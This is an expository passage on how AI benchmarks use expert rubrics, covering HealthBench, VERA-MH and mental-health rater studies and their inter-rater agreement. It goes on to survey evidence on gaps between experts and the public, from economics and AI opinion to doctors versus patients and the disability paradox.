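Conveners who ask for one overall rating of "continue the drug" can't separate the panelists' forecasts from their values. Suppose the panel's best forecasters are stroke specialists, who also mind strokes more and tiredness less than their colleagues do. Giving their ratings more weight because they forecast well would also give their values more influence. To prevent this, conveners have to collect the forecasts separately and apply the weights only to those.

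## AI benchmarks built on expert judgment, and how far the experts agree

A RAND/UCLA panelist gives each procedure a single rating from 1 to 9, but developers of AI benchmarks often ask experts for a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading a response. Rubrics now exist for medical advice, conversations about suicide and, in MoReBench, moral reasoning. Experts can disagree over which criteria a good response should meet and how much each one counts, or over whether a particular response meets them. The agreement figures that benchmark developers publish mostly concern whether responses meet the criteria.

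### How HealthBench turns physicians' judgments into scores

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, describe how it works while introducing a Chinese benchmark of their own. For 5,000 health conversations, most of which AI models had generated, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply gains points for doing something desirable and loses them for doing something undesirable. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is then

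score = total points of all criteria the reply meets / total of all positive points available

Take the reply that the invented 68-year-old woman received, which told her to keep taking her beta-blocker because the protection was worth some tiredness. Suppose two physicians use the same six criteria and agree on which ones the reply meets, but assign different points:

| Criterion | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Met? |
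|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to stop the drug on her own | +10 | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that the drug lowers her risk of a stroke | +5 | +8 | Yes |
| Says that beta-blockers can cause tiredness | +5 | +2 | No |
| Suggests asking her doctor about a lower dose or another drug | +8 | +3 | No |
| Acknowledges what the tiredness is costing her | +4 | +1 | No |
| Dismisses the tiredness as a price worth paying | −7 | −2 | Yes |

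The first physician's points give (10 + 5 − 7)/32, or 25%, and the second's give (10 + 8 − 2)/24, or 67%. They made the same six yes-or-no judgments, so their inter-rater reliability is perfect. They differ only in how much tiredness matters compared with preventing strokes, and a developer who measured agreement on the judgments alone would miss this difference.

Points from other criteria can also make up for a serious omission. A reply that never warned her against stopping the drug on her own would still score 69% with the first physician's points if it met every other positive criterion and avoided the negative one.

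*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the AI grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 when OpenAI's researchers compared it with physicians. The F1 score for the label "met" is high only if the grader finds most of the criteria that physicians marked as met, and physicians usually agree with the ones it marks as met. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking everything as met. Between physicians, macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. The AI grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as another physician would, but this doesn't show whether the physicians are right.

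A smaller version of HealthBench is limited to 34 criteria backed by physician consensus, covering matters such as emergency referrals, asking for missing information and hedging when evidence is uncertain. Strong models meet most of these criteria, and scores close to 100% are hard to interpret. Suppose a model actually fails on 2% of the items, and the grader catches 80% of those failures but wrongly fails 3% of the good replies. The model scores 95.5%, and nearly two-thirds of its recorded failures are the grader's mistakes. A model that actually fails half as often scores 96.2%.

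A nearly saturated subset is useful as a check on basic competence. It can show whether a new model has become worse at recognizing emergencies, and it can give physicians a short list of suspected failures to read. It can't show which of two competent systems gives better advice on questions that divide physicians, because its makers selected criteria that physicians agreed on. That selection tends to remove questions such as how much tiredness is worth accepting to prevent a stroke.

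### What physicians disagree about

Physicians who support a criterion can still disagree about whether a reply meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on the 34 consensus criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. Since 77% of all judgments were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36, or (0.775 − 0.646)/(1 − 0.646).

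Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variance in the labels to differences in how strict the physicians were and 15.8% to differences between criteria, which left 81.8% unexplained. They interpret this remainder as disagreement about particular cases and physicians' inconsistency over time. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes ordinary differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians agree. A kappa of 0.36 means that two physicians' labels share roughly 36% of the variance. Subtracting the 15.8% due to the criteria leaves about 20% for those ordinary differences. Disagreement and inconsistency then account for about 61% of the total, still by far the largest part.

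Almost nothing predicted which cases would divide the physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians whose grading differed most from the others', the rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points, so excluding harsh or lenient graders would do very little to reduce disagreement. No medical specialty differed significantly from any other. A statistical model that used the full text of the conversation, reply and criterion did no better than chance at predicting disagreement.

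Missing information was one of the few things that made a difference. For a subset of 8,526 cases, a separate group process among physicians had already classified the type of uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). Physicians may still disagree about uncertain medicine, because many of the criteria concern how a reply handles uncertainty, and two physicians who would choose different treatments can agree that a reply should have said the evidence was unclear. Criteria about hedging had the lowest rate of disagreement, 19.2%, and those about asking for more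 context had the highest, 30.0%.

Benchmark makers could reduce some of the disagreement by writing fuller conversations, but the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, which can't be measured in the HealthBench data because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

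They also used three AI models to classify the content of the criteria as factual, procedural or normative, and 70.3% came out as normative. The models agreed only moderately, and their individual estimates of the normative share ranged from 71% to 91%. Even at the low end, most of what physicians check in these conversations involves a judgment about how a reply ought to be. Criteria with more normative wording had slightly more disagreement, but a statistical model that combined this wording with the length of the criterion and of the reply explained only 1.2% of the variation.

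This weak relationship could mean that values cause few of the disagreements. Values could still have a large influence on the scores, because a value that all the physicians share causes no disagreement. The comparison also included few factual criteria, because so many were normative.

In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a judgment, so when they disagree there is no majority. A developer who needs an answer key then has to find a third physician, choose one of the two judgments or drop the case. Dropping the cases where physicians disagree makes the benchmark look more reliable but removes the borderline replies, where disagreement is most common.

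### When graders know the user's circumstances

Graders who lack facts about the user may make different assumptions and disagree, or make the same assumption and agree on a judgment that is wrong for that user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied how much the missing facts matter. They wrote general questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, heavy debt, a chronic illness and little support from family or friends.

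OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a particular profile. The answers scored about 5 (safe) for the generic user, but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Medium vulnerability lowered the score by about a point for health questions but made little difference for financial ones.

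In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether answers would be safer if users supplied the missing facts themselves, by adding one, three or five personal details to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the safety scores rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. Scores did not differ significantly between the details that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, partly because the two lists overlapped heavily.

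The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's ratings against human experts. A grader may also lower its rating simply because a long list of someone's troubles suggests that it is expected to find danger. The direction of the effect is more credible because it appeared for all three models and in both subjects, and because advice to cut spending or exercise harder carries different risks for different people. Every expert on a panel could therefore agree that a reply is safe for an average patient without knowing anything about the patient who will act on it.

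### Three psychiatrists with different outlooks

Two 2026 studies in mental health reached almost opposite results about whether clinicians agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 to messages from invented users. The users' problems included suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practicing together, each psychiatrist rated every reply alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

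The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and it was 0.269 with all the ratings pooled. Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters *k* needed for an average with reliability *R*, when a single rater's reliability is *r*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

For *R* = 0.75 and *r* = 0.269, this is 0.75 × 0.731/(0.269 × 0.25), or 8.2, so a developer would need nine psychiatrists. Some individual factors would take many more:

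| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| All ratings pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 |

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three clinical outlooks. Expert A put safety first and asked of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" Harmless replies generally passed, and Expert A gave the highest ratings on average (4.19). Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and objected to replies that were safe but so cold that someone might close the chat and not try again. Expert C, the strictest, stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another.

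The experts disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while A averaged 3.8. Both positions are reasonable, because a user who mistakes a chatbot for a therapist could come to harm, and so could a distressed user who feels dismissed by yet another disclaimer.

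Other evidence for deep differences in outlook is weaker. The version of the intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Their rubric may also have caused some of the conflict over boundaries. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep doesn't fully fit any of the five descriptions, so C may have taken the first half of the wording literally. The researchers also interpret C's high harm scores to mean that C considered the replies more dangerous, but on their printed scale a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C followed that scale, C considered the replies safer than any other rater did.

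Jafari and colleagues emphasize that the experts disagreed most on the most dangerous subjects. Ratings deviated from the group's mean by an average of about 0.60 points for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The low reliability on every subject should worry developers more.

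### Why averaging may not give the right answer

A developer could recruit nine psychiatrists and report a reliability of about 0.77, but Jafari and colleagues deny that the average rating would be ground truth. Their first reason is that an average of conflicting outlooks represents nobody's clinical judgment. When expert A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and expert C gives it 2, the mean is 3. On the rubric, a 3 describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still "mildly over-directive", which is not how either expert sees the reply.

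This can't be the whole argument, because an average may be accurate even if nobody gave that answer. The crowd's average guess of the weight of Galton's ox was useful because the ox had a true weight. Averaging A's and C's ratings helps only if there is a correct rating that both of them miss.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that a ground truth exists. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Their doubt is convincing for boundaries, where Experts A and C want different things from a chatbot, but less so for the likelihood of harm, which the rubric defines as the probability that a user will act on harmful content. Researchers could in principle measure how often users do that, so psychiatrists' estimates can be too high or too low, and averaging them could reduce the error.

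The Spearman–Brown calculation also assumes that the six additional psychiatrists would resemble the first three. Their average would then be a steady estimate of what that mix of psychiatrists thinks. If a developer recruited mostly people trained in cultural psychiatry, as C was, the average might be just as steady but considerably lower.

Jafari and colleagues also reject having the experts talk until they agree. They argue that longer training could lead the experts to conform to the group, and that A and C could agree about boundaries only if one of them gave up a considered position. They recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before they start and that developers keep the ratings separate by outlook, which would at least make the choice of outlook visible. The study had three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States and each with a different outlook, so it can't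 separate the effect of an outlook from one person's habits. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof and call for larger panels.

### Six clinicians with a detailed rubric

Spring Health, a mental health company, developed VERA-MH to test how safely chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial in which 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations using a rubric, with little training. At least three clinicians rated each conversation. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating only 43% of the time. They agreed most often on whether the chatbot had detected a risk (48%) and least often on whether it had taken appropriate action (36%). These results are about as discouraging as the three psychiatrists' results.

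The developers then revised the rubric and trained the raters more thoroughly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested the new version by having six clinicians, all Spring Health employees, rate 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. AI models played the users, following ten profiles that ranged from no risk of suicide to immediate risk. For each of five dimensions, the clinicians' answers to 30 specific items determined one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant. After every 30 conversations, the researchers checked the clinicians' agreement and gave them general feedback.

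Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists in the Stanford study with all ratings pooled. Pairs of Spring Health clinicians now gave the same rating 83% of the time. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the improvement to the form's structure, which works like a flow chart. The grader answers one narrow question at a time, usually yes or no, starting with the most serious failures, and the first failure found determines the rating for that dimension. This explanation is plausible, but the rubric, the training, the raters and the conversations all changed between the two trials, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

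The rubric also settled in advance some questions on which the psychiatrists had disagreed. It classifies a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as suboptimal, with low potential for harm. If experts A and C had used this form, they would have had to give such a reply the same rating, whatever they thought of the rule. They would have agreed that the reminder was missing, but the people who wrote the rubric would have decided how much that mattered.

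That may be sensible, since a safety test needs some fixed standard. The writers drew on clinical guidelines and research, and they held a public consultation that included suicide prevention experts and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. But an alpha of 0.77 shows only that trained clinicians can apply the standard consistently. To support the standard, the developers would have to show that independent experts endorse its rules or, better, that people who talk to high-scoring chatbots are safer. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet know whether the results apply to real users.

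The remaining disagreements could be large. The three clinicians were not unanimous in 25% of their ratings of a dimension. When two of them differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 27.5% of the disagreements. A flow chart reduces the number of disagreements but makes some of them larger, because clinicians may disagree on a single item, such as whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts clearly enough, and that item can move the rating from the best category to the worst.

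Bentley and colleagues also compared the clinicians with AI graders that used the same form. With GPT-4o as the grader, alpha against the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81. That is slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, but it doesn't show that the model is the better judge, because a majority of three ratings varies less than one clinician's rating. Four AI graders identified between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings, so an automated test would miss about 15% to 23% of the failures that clinicians considered most serious.

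Bentley and colleagues warn that clinicians from one organization may agree partly because they share its procedures, culture and approach to risk. The six clinicians shared an employer, a training course and a form. Independent clinicians could test this by rating the same 90 conversations, which are publicly available. Later benchmarks have recruited more people, such as the more than 80 licensed experts for MentalHealthBench in September 2026, but a large panel can also share a source of error. The answer key may also change for good reasons. Belli and colleagues expect views of best practice to evolve and say the guidance might change "even dramatically" over time, so a chatbot's score means little without the version of the rubric used.

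OpenAI's results fall between these two extremes. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed 71% to 77% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If the clinicians were choosing between "desirable" and "undesirable" and used each label half the time, 74% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.48. If they called 80% of the replies desirable, the kappa would be only 0.19.

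### Agreement depends on the question and on the replies

Clinicians can agree reasonably well without training if the question is factual enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians, working alone and without calibration, judged whether AI models' answers to German medical exam questions were correct. Their mean kappa was 0.61, but their alpha was only 0.21 when they rated each question as easy, medium or hard. They could see a reference answer while judging correctness, which must have helped, but had no such guide to difficulty. This fits the view that a panel is most dependable where its members can check a fact.

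Agreement also depends on which answers the experts grade. Zheng and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, and a separate group of 45 more senior physicians graded the same answers from 11 AI models to 250 of the cases, producing 82,500 pairs of judgments. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.77, but it ranged from 0.71 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2.

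The cases, criteria and physician groups were the same for each model, although the individual graders varied. Zheng and colleagues found that low agreement often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to go to an emergency room or which drugs to avoid. Some physicians give credit for what an answer implies, while others want it stated. Jafari and colleagues also found that disagreement depended on the model. On boundaries, for instance, their psychiatrists differed more over GPT-5's replies than over any other model's. The reliability of an answer key therefore depends partly on the systems it scores, and a figure obtained with last year's models may not hold for this year's.

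Many of the criteria in ClinConsensus are also specific to China. Physicians wrote them using a list of 73 general standards, which include following Chinese law on internet medical services, preferring Chinese guidelines to foreign ones and not suggesting drugs not yet approved in China. These rules are reasonable for a chatbot in China, but they show that physicians can agree on a criterion because it is the local convention. Physicians in another country might well agree on a different one.

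Zheng and colleagues tested doctors on the benchmark's own rubric, which few benchmark makers do. Physicians from leading Chinese hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them. The answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. When physicians graded the 11 AI models, they marked 51% to 54% of the criteria as met, even though the benchmark's makers had left out cases that were easy for earlier models.

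The researchers used the doctors' result to set a threshold. A reply that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit, and one that meets *s* criteria gets (*s* − 9)/21. A reply that meets 12 of the 30 criteria thus gets 14% instead of 40%. Under this rule, with a strict AI grader, the best model's score fell from 52% to 33%. The threshold prevents a reply from getting credit for meeting only a few criteria, but it treats every criterion as equally important, so a reply can pass even if it omits a warning the patient needed.

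The doctors' low score has at least two possible explanations. The AI models may give more complete advice, or the rubric may reward thoroughness beyond what helps a patient, since a doctor who expects to see someone again next week has little reason to mention everything today. Experiments in which physicians edit AI answers are also relevant. Either way, the physicians who wrote the criteria described an ideal answer, which differs a great deal from what physicians write when they answer patients themselves. For the woman on the beta-blocker, a rubric might award points for listing every side effect and every alternative drug, when a short reply acknowledging that her tiredness matters and sending her back to her doctor might serve her better.

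## Surveys comparing experts with the public and with patients

A physician who gives few points to the woman's tiredness may know something about beta-blockers that she doesn't, or may mind tiredness less than she does. The physicians' answers alone can't show which. Surveys that put the same question to experts and to other people can measure the difference between the two groups' answers, called the expert-public gap, and some also collect evidence about its cause.

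### Economists and households

In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) compared the views of 41 economists on the Clark Center panel with those of representative samples of about 1,000 US households. They put 19 of the panel's statements to the households between December 2011 and December 2012, and counted each economist's vote equally. The share who agreed with a statement differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average.

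The table gives six of the statements. The last two columns leave out everyone who was uncertain or had no opinion.

| | Households who agree | Economists who agree | Households with a view who agree | Economists with a view who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| The NAFTA trade deal made the average citizen better off | 46% | 95% | 55% | 100% |
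| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 46% | 92% | 52% | 94% |
| The stimulus was worth its cost | 43% | 53% | 50% | 79% |
| Typical chief executives are overpaid | 67% | 39% | 74% | 81% |
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 56% | 51% | 62% | 90% |

Some of these gaps change greatly when "uncertain" answers are excluded. On executive pay, about half the economists were uncertain, and those with a view were slightly more critical than the households. When the uncertain economists are included, the households seem far more critical. On vouchers, excluding "uncertain" answers widens the gap from five points to 28. A developer who compares a panel with the public therefore needs to report how many people in each group declined to take a side.

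Sapienza and Zingales also found wider gaps on questions where fewer economists were uncertain, so economists seem to differ most from the public where they agree most with each other. This is partly arithmetic: on 14 of the 19 statements, between 40% and 70% of households agreed, so a unanimous panel would have differed from them by at least 30 points whether it agreed or disagreed.

### Scientists and AI experts

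Pew Research Center (2015) found gaps at least as large between the public and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who work in many fields. Pew surveyed 2,002 adults and 3,748 scientists, according to Live Science's *From GMOs to Climate, Public Disagrees with Scientists*. Of the scientists, 88% considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, and 89% favored using animals in research, compared with 47% of the public.

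These gaps of 51 and 42 points are similar in size but concern different kinds of question, so the size of a gap doesn't indicate which kind caused it. Feeding studies and health records can show whether modified food harms the people who eat it, but no study can settle how much animal suffering is acceptable for the sake of medical knowledge. Scientists who experiment on animals also have a stake in the answer to that second question.

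In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. They recruited the adults by random sampling of home addresses. No complete list of AI experts exists, so they invited authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who lived in the US, and did not weight the experts' answers.

| | AI experts | US adults |
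|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

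General optimism can't explain the whole pattern, because experts were much more likely than the public to expect job losses among truck drivers. The two rows about personal benefit and harm may not show a disagreement. An AI researcher who expects to benefit and a cashier who expects to be harmed can both be right, because each is predicting the effects on their own life. Most questions about a person's interest depend on that person's life in the same way, so an expert's answer about their own life doesn't correct anyone else's.

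The experts' figures also depend on the ratio of men to women in the sample. Among the men, 63% expected a positive effect on the US, compared with 36% of the women. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the respondents were men, and a sample with equal numbers would have given about 50%. The public's views have changed little. In late June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 51% and 11% in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

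*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. More than half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI will by then be able to do at least four-fifths of their own current work. The discovery question has the same answer for everyone, and we will probably know it by 2030. The work question is about each respondent's own job, so a programmer and a nurse can give opposite answers without contradicting each other.

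*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, reports that the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel and could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The 1,334 staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. In a second survey, of 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%, up from 39% in August. The staff know the technology well, but they also chose to work on it and many profit from its success, so their confidence is hard to interpret.

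### How doctors and patients trade strokes against bleeding

A 2001 study by P.J. Devereaux and colleagues in the *BMJ* addresses the woman's question much more directly. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of a stroke by letting blood clots form. Warfarin reduces that risk more than aspirin does, but both drugs can cause severe bleeding. The researchers interviewed 63 doctors who treated the condition and 61 patients at high risk of developing it. Everyone received the same descriptions of a stroke and a severe bleed. The interviewers then varied the numbers of strokes and bleeds to find when each person would no longer choose the drug.

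| Per 100 people treated for two years | Patients' average | Doctors' average |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes that warfarin must prevent | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 | 6.7 |

The patients feared strokes more than the doctors did, and feared bleeding less. If a drug like warfarin caused 14 extra bleeds per 100 people, the average patient would take it and the average doctor would advise against it. An answer key based on the doctors' votes would therefore count the average patient's choice as wrong.

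Doctors may dread bleeding because they feel responsible for harm from a drug they prescribed, but attribute a stroke in an untreated patient to the disease. In 2006, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues found support for this in Canadian records. Doctors were less likely to prescribe warfarin to their next patients after one of their patients had a major bleed on it, but their prescribing did not change significantly after a patient who was not taking it had a stroke.

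But in the 2011 interviews about heart attacks, many older people turned down a useful drug because of mild fatigue or nausea. A developer therefore can't correct a panel of doctors with a simple rule, such as assuming that patients mind side effects more. A panel of patients wouldn't give the woman her answer either, because patients also differ from one another. Their limits for bleeding on warfarin had a standard deviation of 7.1. If the limits roughly followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen patients would differ by about eight bleeds on average, slightly more than the difference between the average patient and the average doctor.

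Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn argued in a 2012 article, *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, that doctors often don't know what their patients want, which makes it harder to advise them well. Doctors believed that 71% of women with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of the patients did. They also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. The surveys were small, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but sample size can't explain the 64-point gap in the breast cancer question.

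The question of what patients want has a correct answer, and the doctors got it wrong, but patients can also be wrong about what a treatment will do. Mulley and colleagues also report that 40% fewer men with benign prostate disease wanted surgery after learning about its risks to their sex lives. They recommend that doctors "diagnose" a patient's preferences as carefully as the disease, by explaining the options and then asking what the patient wants. A chatbot could do the same, but it has little opportunity to ask when a benchmark scores a single reply.

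### The disability paradox

People with disabilities tend to rate their lives much higher than others expect. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger named this the disability paradox in 1999. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54% of those whose disabilities were serious and lasting described their quality of life as good or excellent.

Medical training does not seem to prevent the misjudgment. In 1994 Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked 233 emergency care providers, including doctors and nurses, to imagine life after a severe spinal cord injury. 17% expected their quality of life to be average or better, whereas 86% of people with such injuries said theirs was. 18% of the providers thought they would be glad to be alive, compared with 92% of the injured people. A panel of these experts would have agreed strongly but been badly wrong about how such patients would feel.

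The usual explanation is that people adapt. They learn new skills, find new sources of pleasure and stop comparing each day with their old life, while outsiders mainly picture the loss. Jason Riis and colleagues tested this in 2005 with kidney patients on dialysis. For a week, handheld computers prompted the patients and a matched group of healthy people to record their mood at random times. The two groups' moods were about the same, although the healthy people predicted that dialysis would make them far more miserable.

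Some philosophers and economists think adaptation makes the ratings less trustworthy. Amartya Sen warned that people in lasting hardship may learn to want little and to be grateful for small mercies, so their contentment doesn't prove they have enough. People may also use the rating scale differently after a serious injury, so that "good" comes to mean good under the circumstances.

Elizabeth Barnes replies in *The Minority Body* (2016) that this reasoning assumes what it needs to show. We dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction as mere adaptation only if we already believe that disability makes life worse, and we could in the same way dismiss the satisfaction of anyone whose life we wouldn't choose. Non-disabled people have also adapted their preferences to the bodies they have. Barnes's reply defeats the attempt to dismiss all such testimony, but it leaves open whether a particular person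 has settled for too little. Evidence that the person never knew about better options would be a reason to think so.

Adaptation also has limits. Richard Lucas followed people in German and British household surveys for years and found that their satisfaction dropped when they became disabled and did not fully recover. Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. Former patients said they would give up more of their remaining life to avoid a colostomy than current patients would. Both groups had lived with the condition, so experience alone can't determine which group's rating to use.

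Which of these ratings to use depends partly on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist would give the most weight to the dialysis patients' mood records. A desire theorist would ask what the patients want, and an objective list theorist might count the hours on the machine as a loss even when the patients are cheerful.

### Philosophers and lay people on well-being

Experts on well-being have not reached consensus about what it is. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, though not everyone answered every question. About 53% accepted or leaned toward an objective list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism or a similar view based on experience. Under the 75% threshold common in Delphi studies, no theory would qualify as a consensus view. Philosophers agreed much more about Nozick's experience machine, which about 77% would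 refuse to enter and 13% would enter, but people who reject hedonism can still disagree about what should replace it.

In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Markus Kneer and Dan Haybron tested when lay people judge that someone is "happy", is "doing well" or has "a good life". They wrote short descriptions of people, varying each person's state of mind and outward circumstances separately. State of mind mattered most for every term. For about two-thirds of participants, circumstances made no difference to whether someone was "happy", but they had some influence on "doing well" and "a good life".

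In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, the same researchers asked participants about people who took part in wrongdoing that their society approved of. Most participants thought this made the life less good, but no less happy and no lower in well-being. A rubric's result could therefore depend on whether it asks graders if a reply will make the user happy, help the user do well or contribute to a good life.

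Lay people seem to give more weight to feelings than most philosophers do, but the results aren't directly comparable. Kneer and Haybron studied how people apply words to particular cases, whereas the philosophers chose among general theories. This difference in task could produce a gap even between people who would agree about the woman's tablets.

### Separating the causes of a gap

Experts and lay people can give different answers because the experts know more, or because the two groups have different values or interests at stake, trust different institutions, or read the question differently. Researchers have several ways to tell these causes apart, and each has weaknesses.

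One method uses statistics to estimate "enlightened preferences," meaning what people would think if they knew more but were otherwise the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of the public and 90% of economists think a trade deal helps most citizens. A high income raises agreement by 10 points, and 80% of the economists but only 30% of the public have high incomes. Income then accounts for (0.8 − 0.3) × 10 = 5 points of the gap. If the groups differ in no other way except their training in economics, the analyst attributes the remaining 40 points to that training and estimates that 85% of an enlightened public would agree.

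The economist Bryan Caplan applied this method to a 1996 survey of 1,510 American adults and 250 economists with PhDs. Most of the gap between the two groups remained after he controlled for income, ideology and other characteristics. According to the economics blog post *why we cannot have nice things* (2013), he found that the public was more pessimistic than economists, more hostile to foreigners and business, and fonder of make-work projects. Caplan concluded that the public is systematically mistaken about economics.

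The remainder contains everything the analyst failed to measure. People who already like markets may be more likely to study economics, and a doctoral program may teach values along with facts. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, objects that Caplan treats economists as the standard of truth on questions that are partly political. In many of his survey's questions, respondents judged whether something was a "major" or "minor" reason for the economy's problems, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what counts as major. Controlling for ideology helps with the objection about values, but a few survey questions about political leanings can't capture everything economists have in common.

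Sapienza and Zingales also experimented by telling one sample of households that "nearly all economic experts agree" with a statement before asking for their views, and comparing the answers with those of an earlier sample.

| | Not told | Told | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is cheaper than car standards | 23% | 26% | 93% |
| NAFTA made citizens better off | 46% | 51% | 95% |
| Few investors can predict a stock's price | 55% | 43% | 100% |

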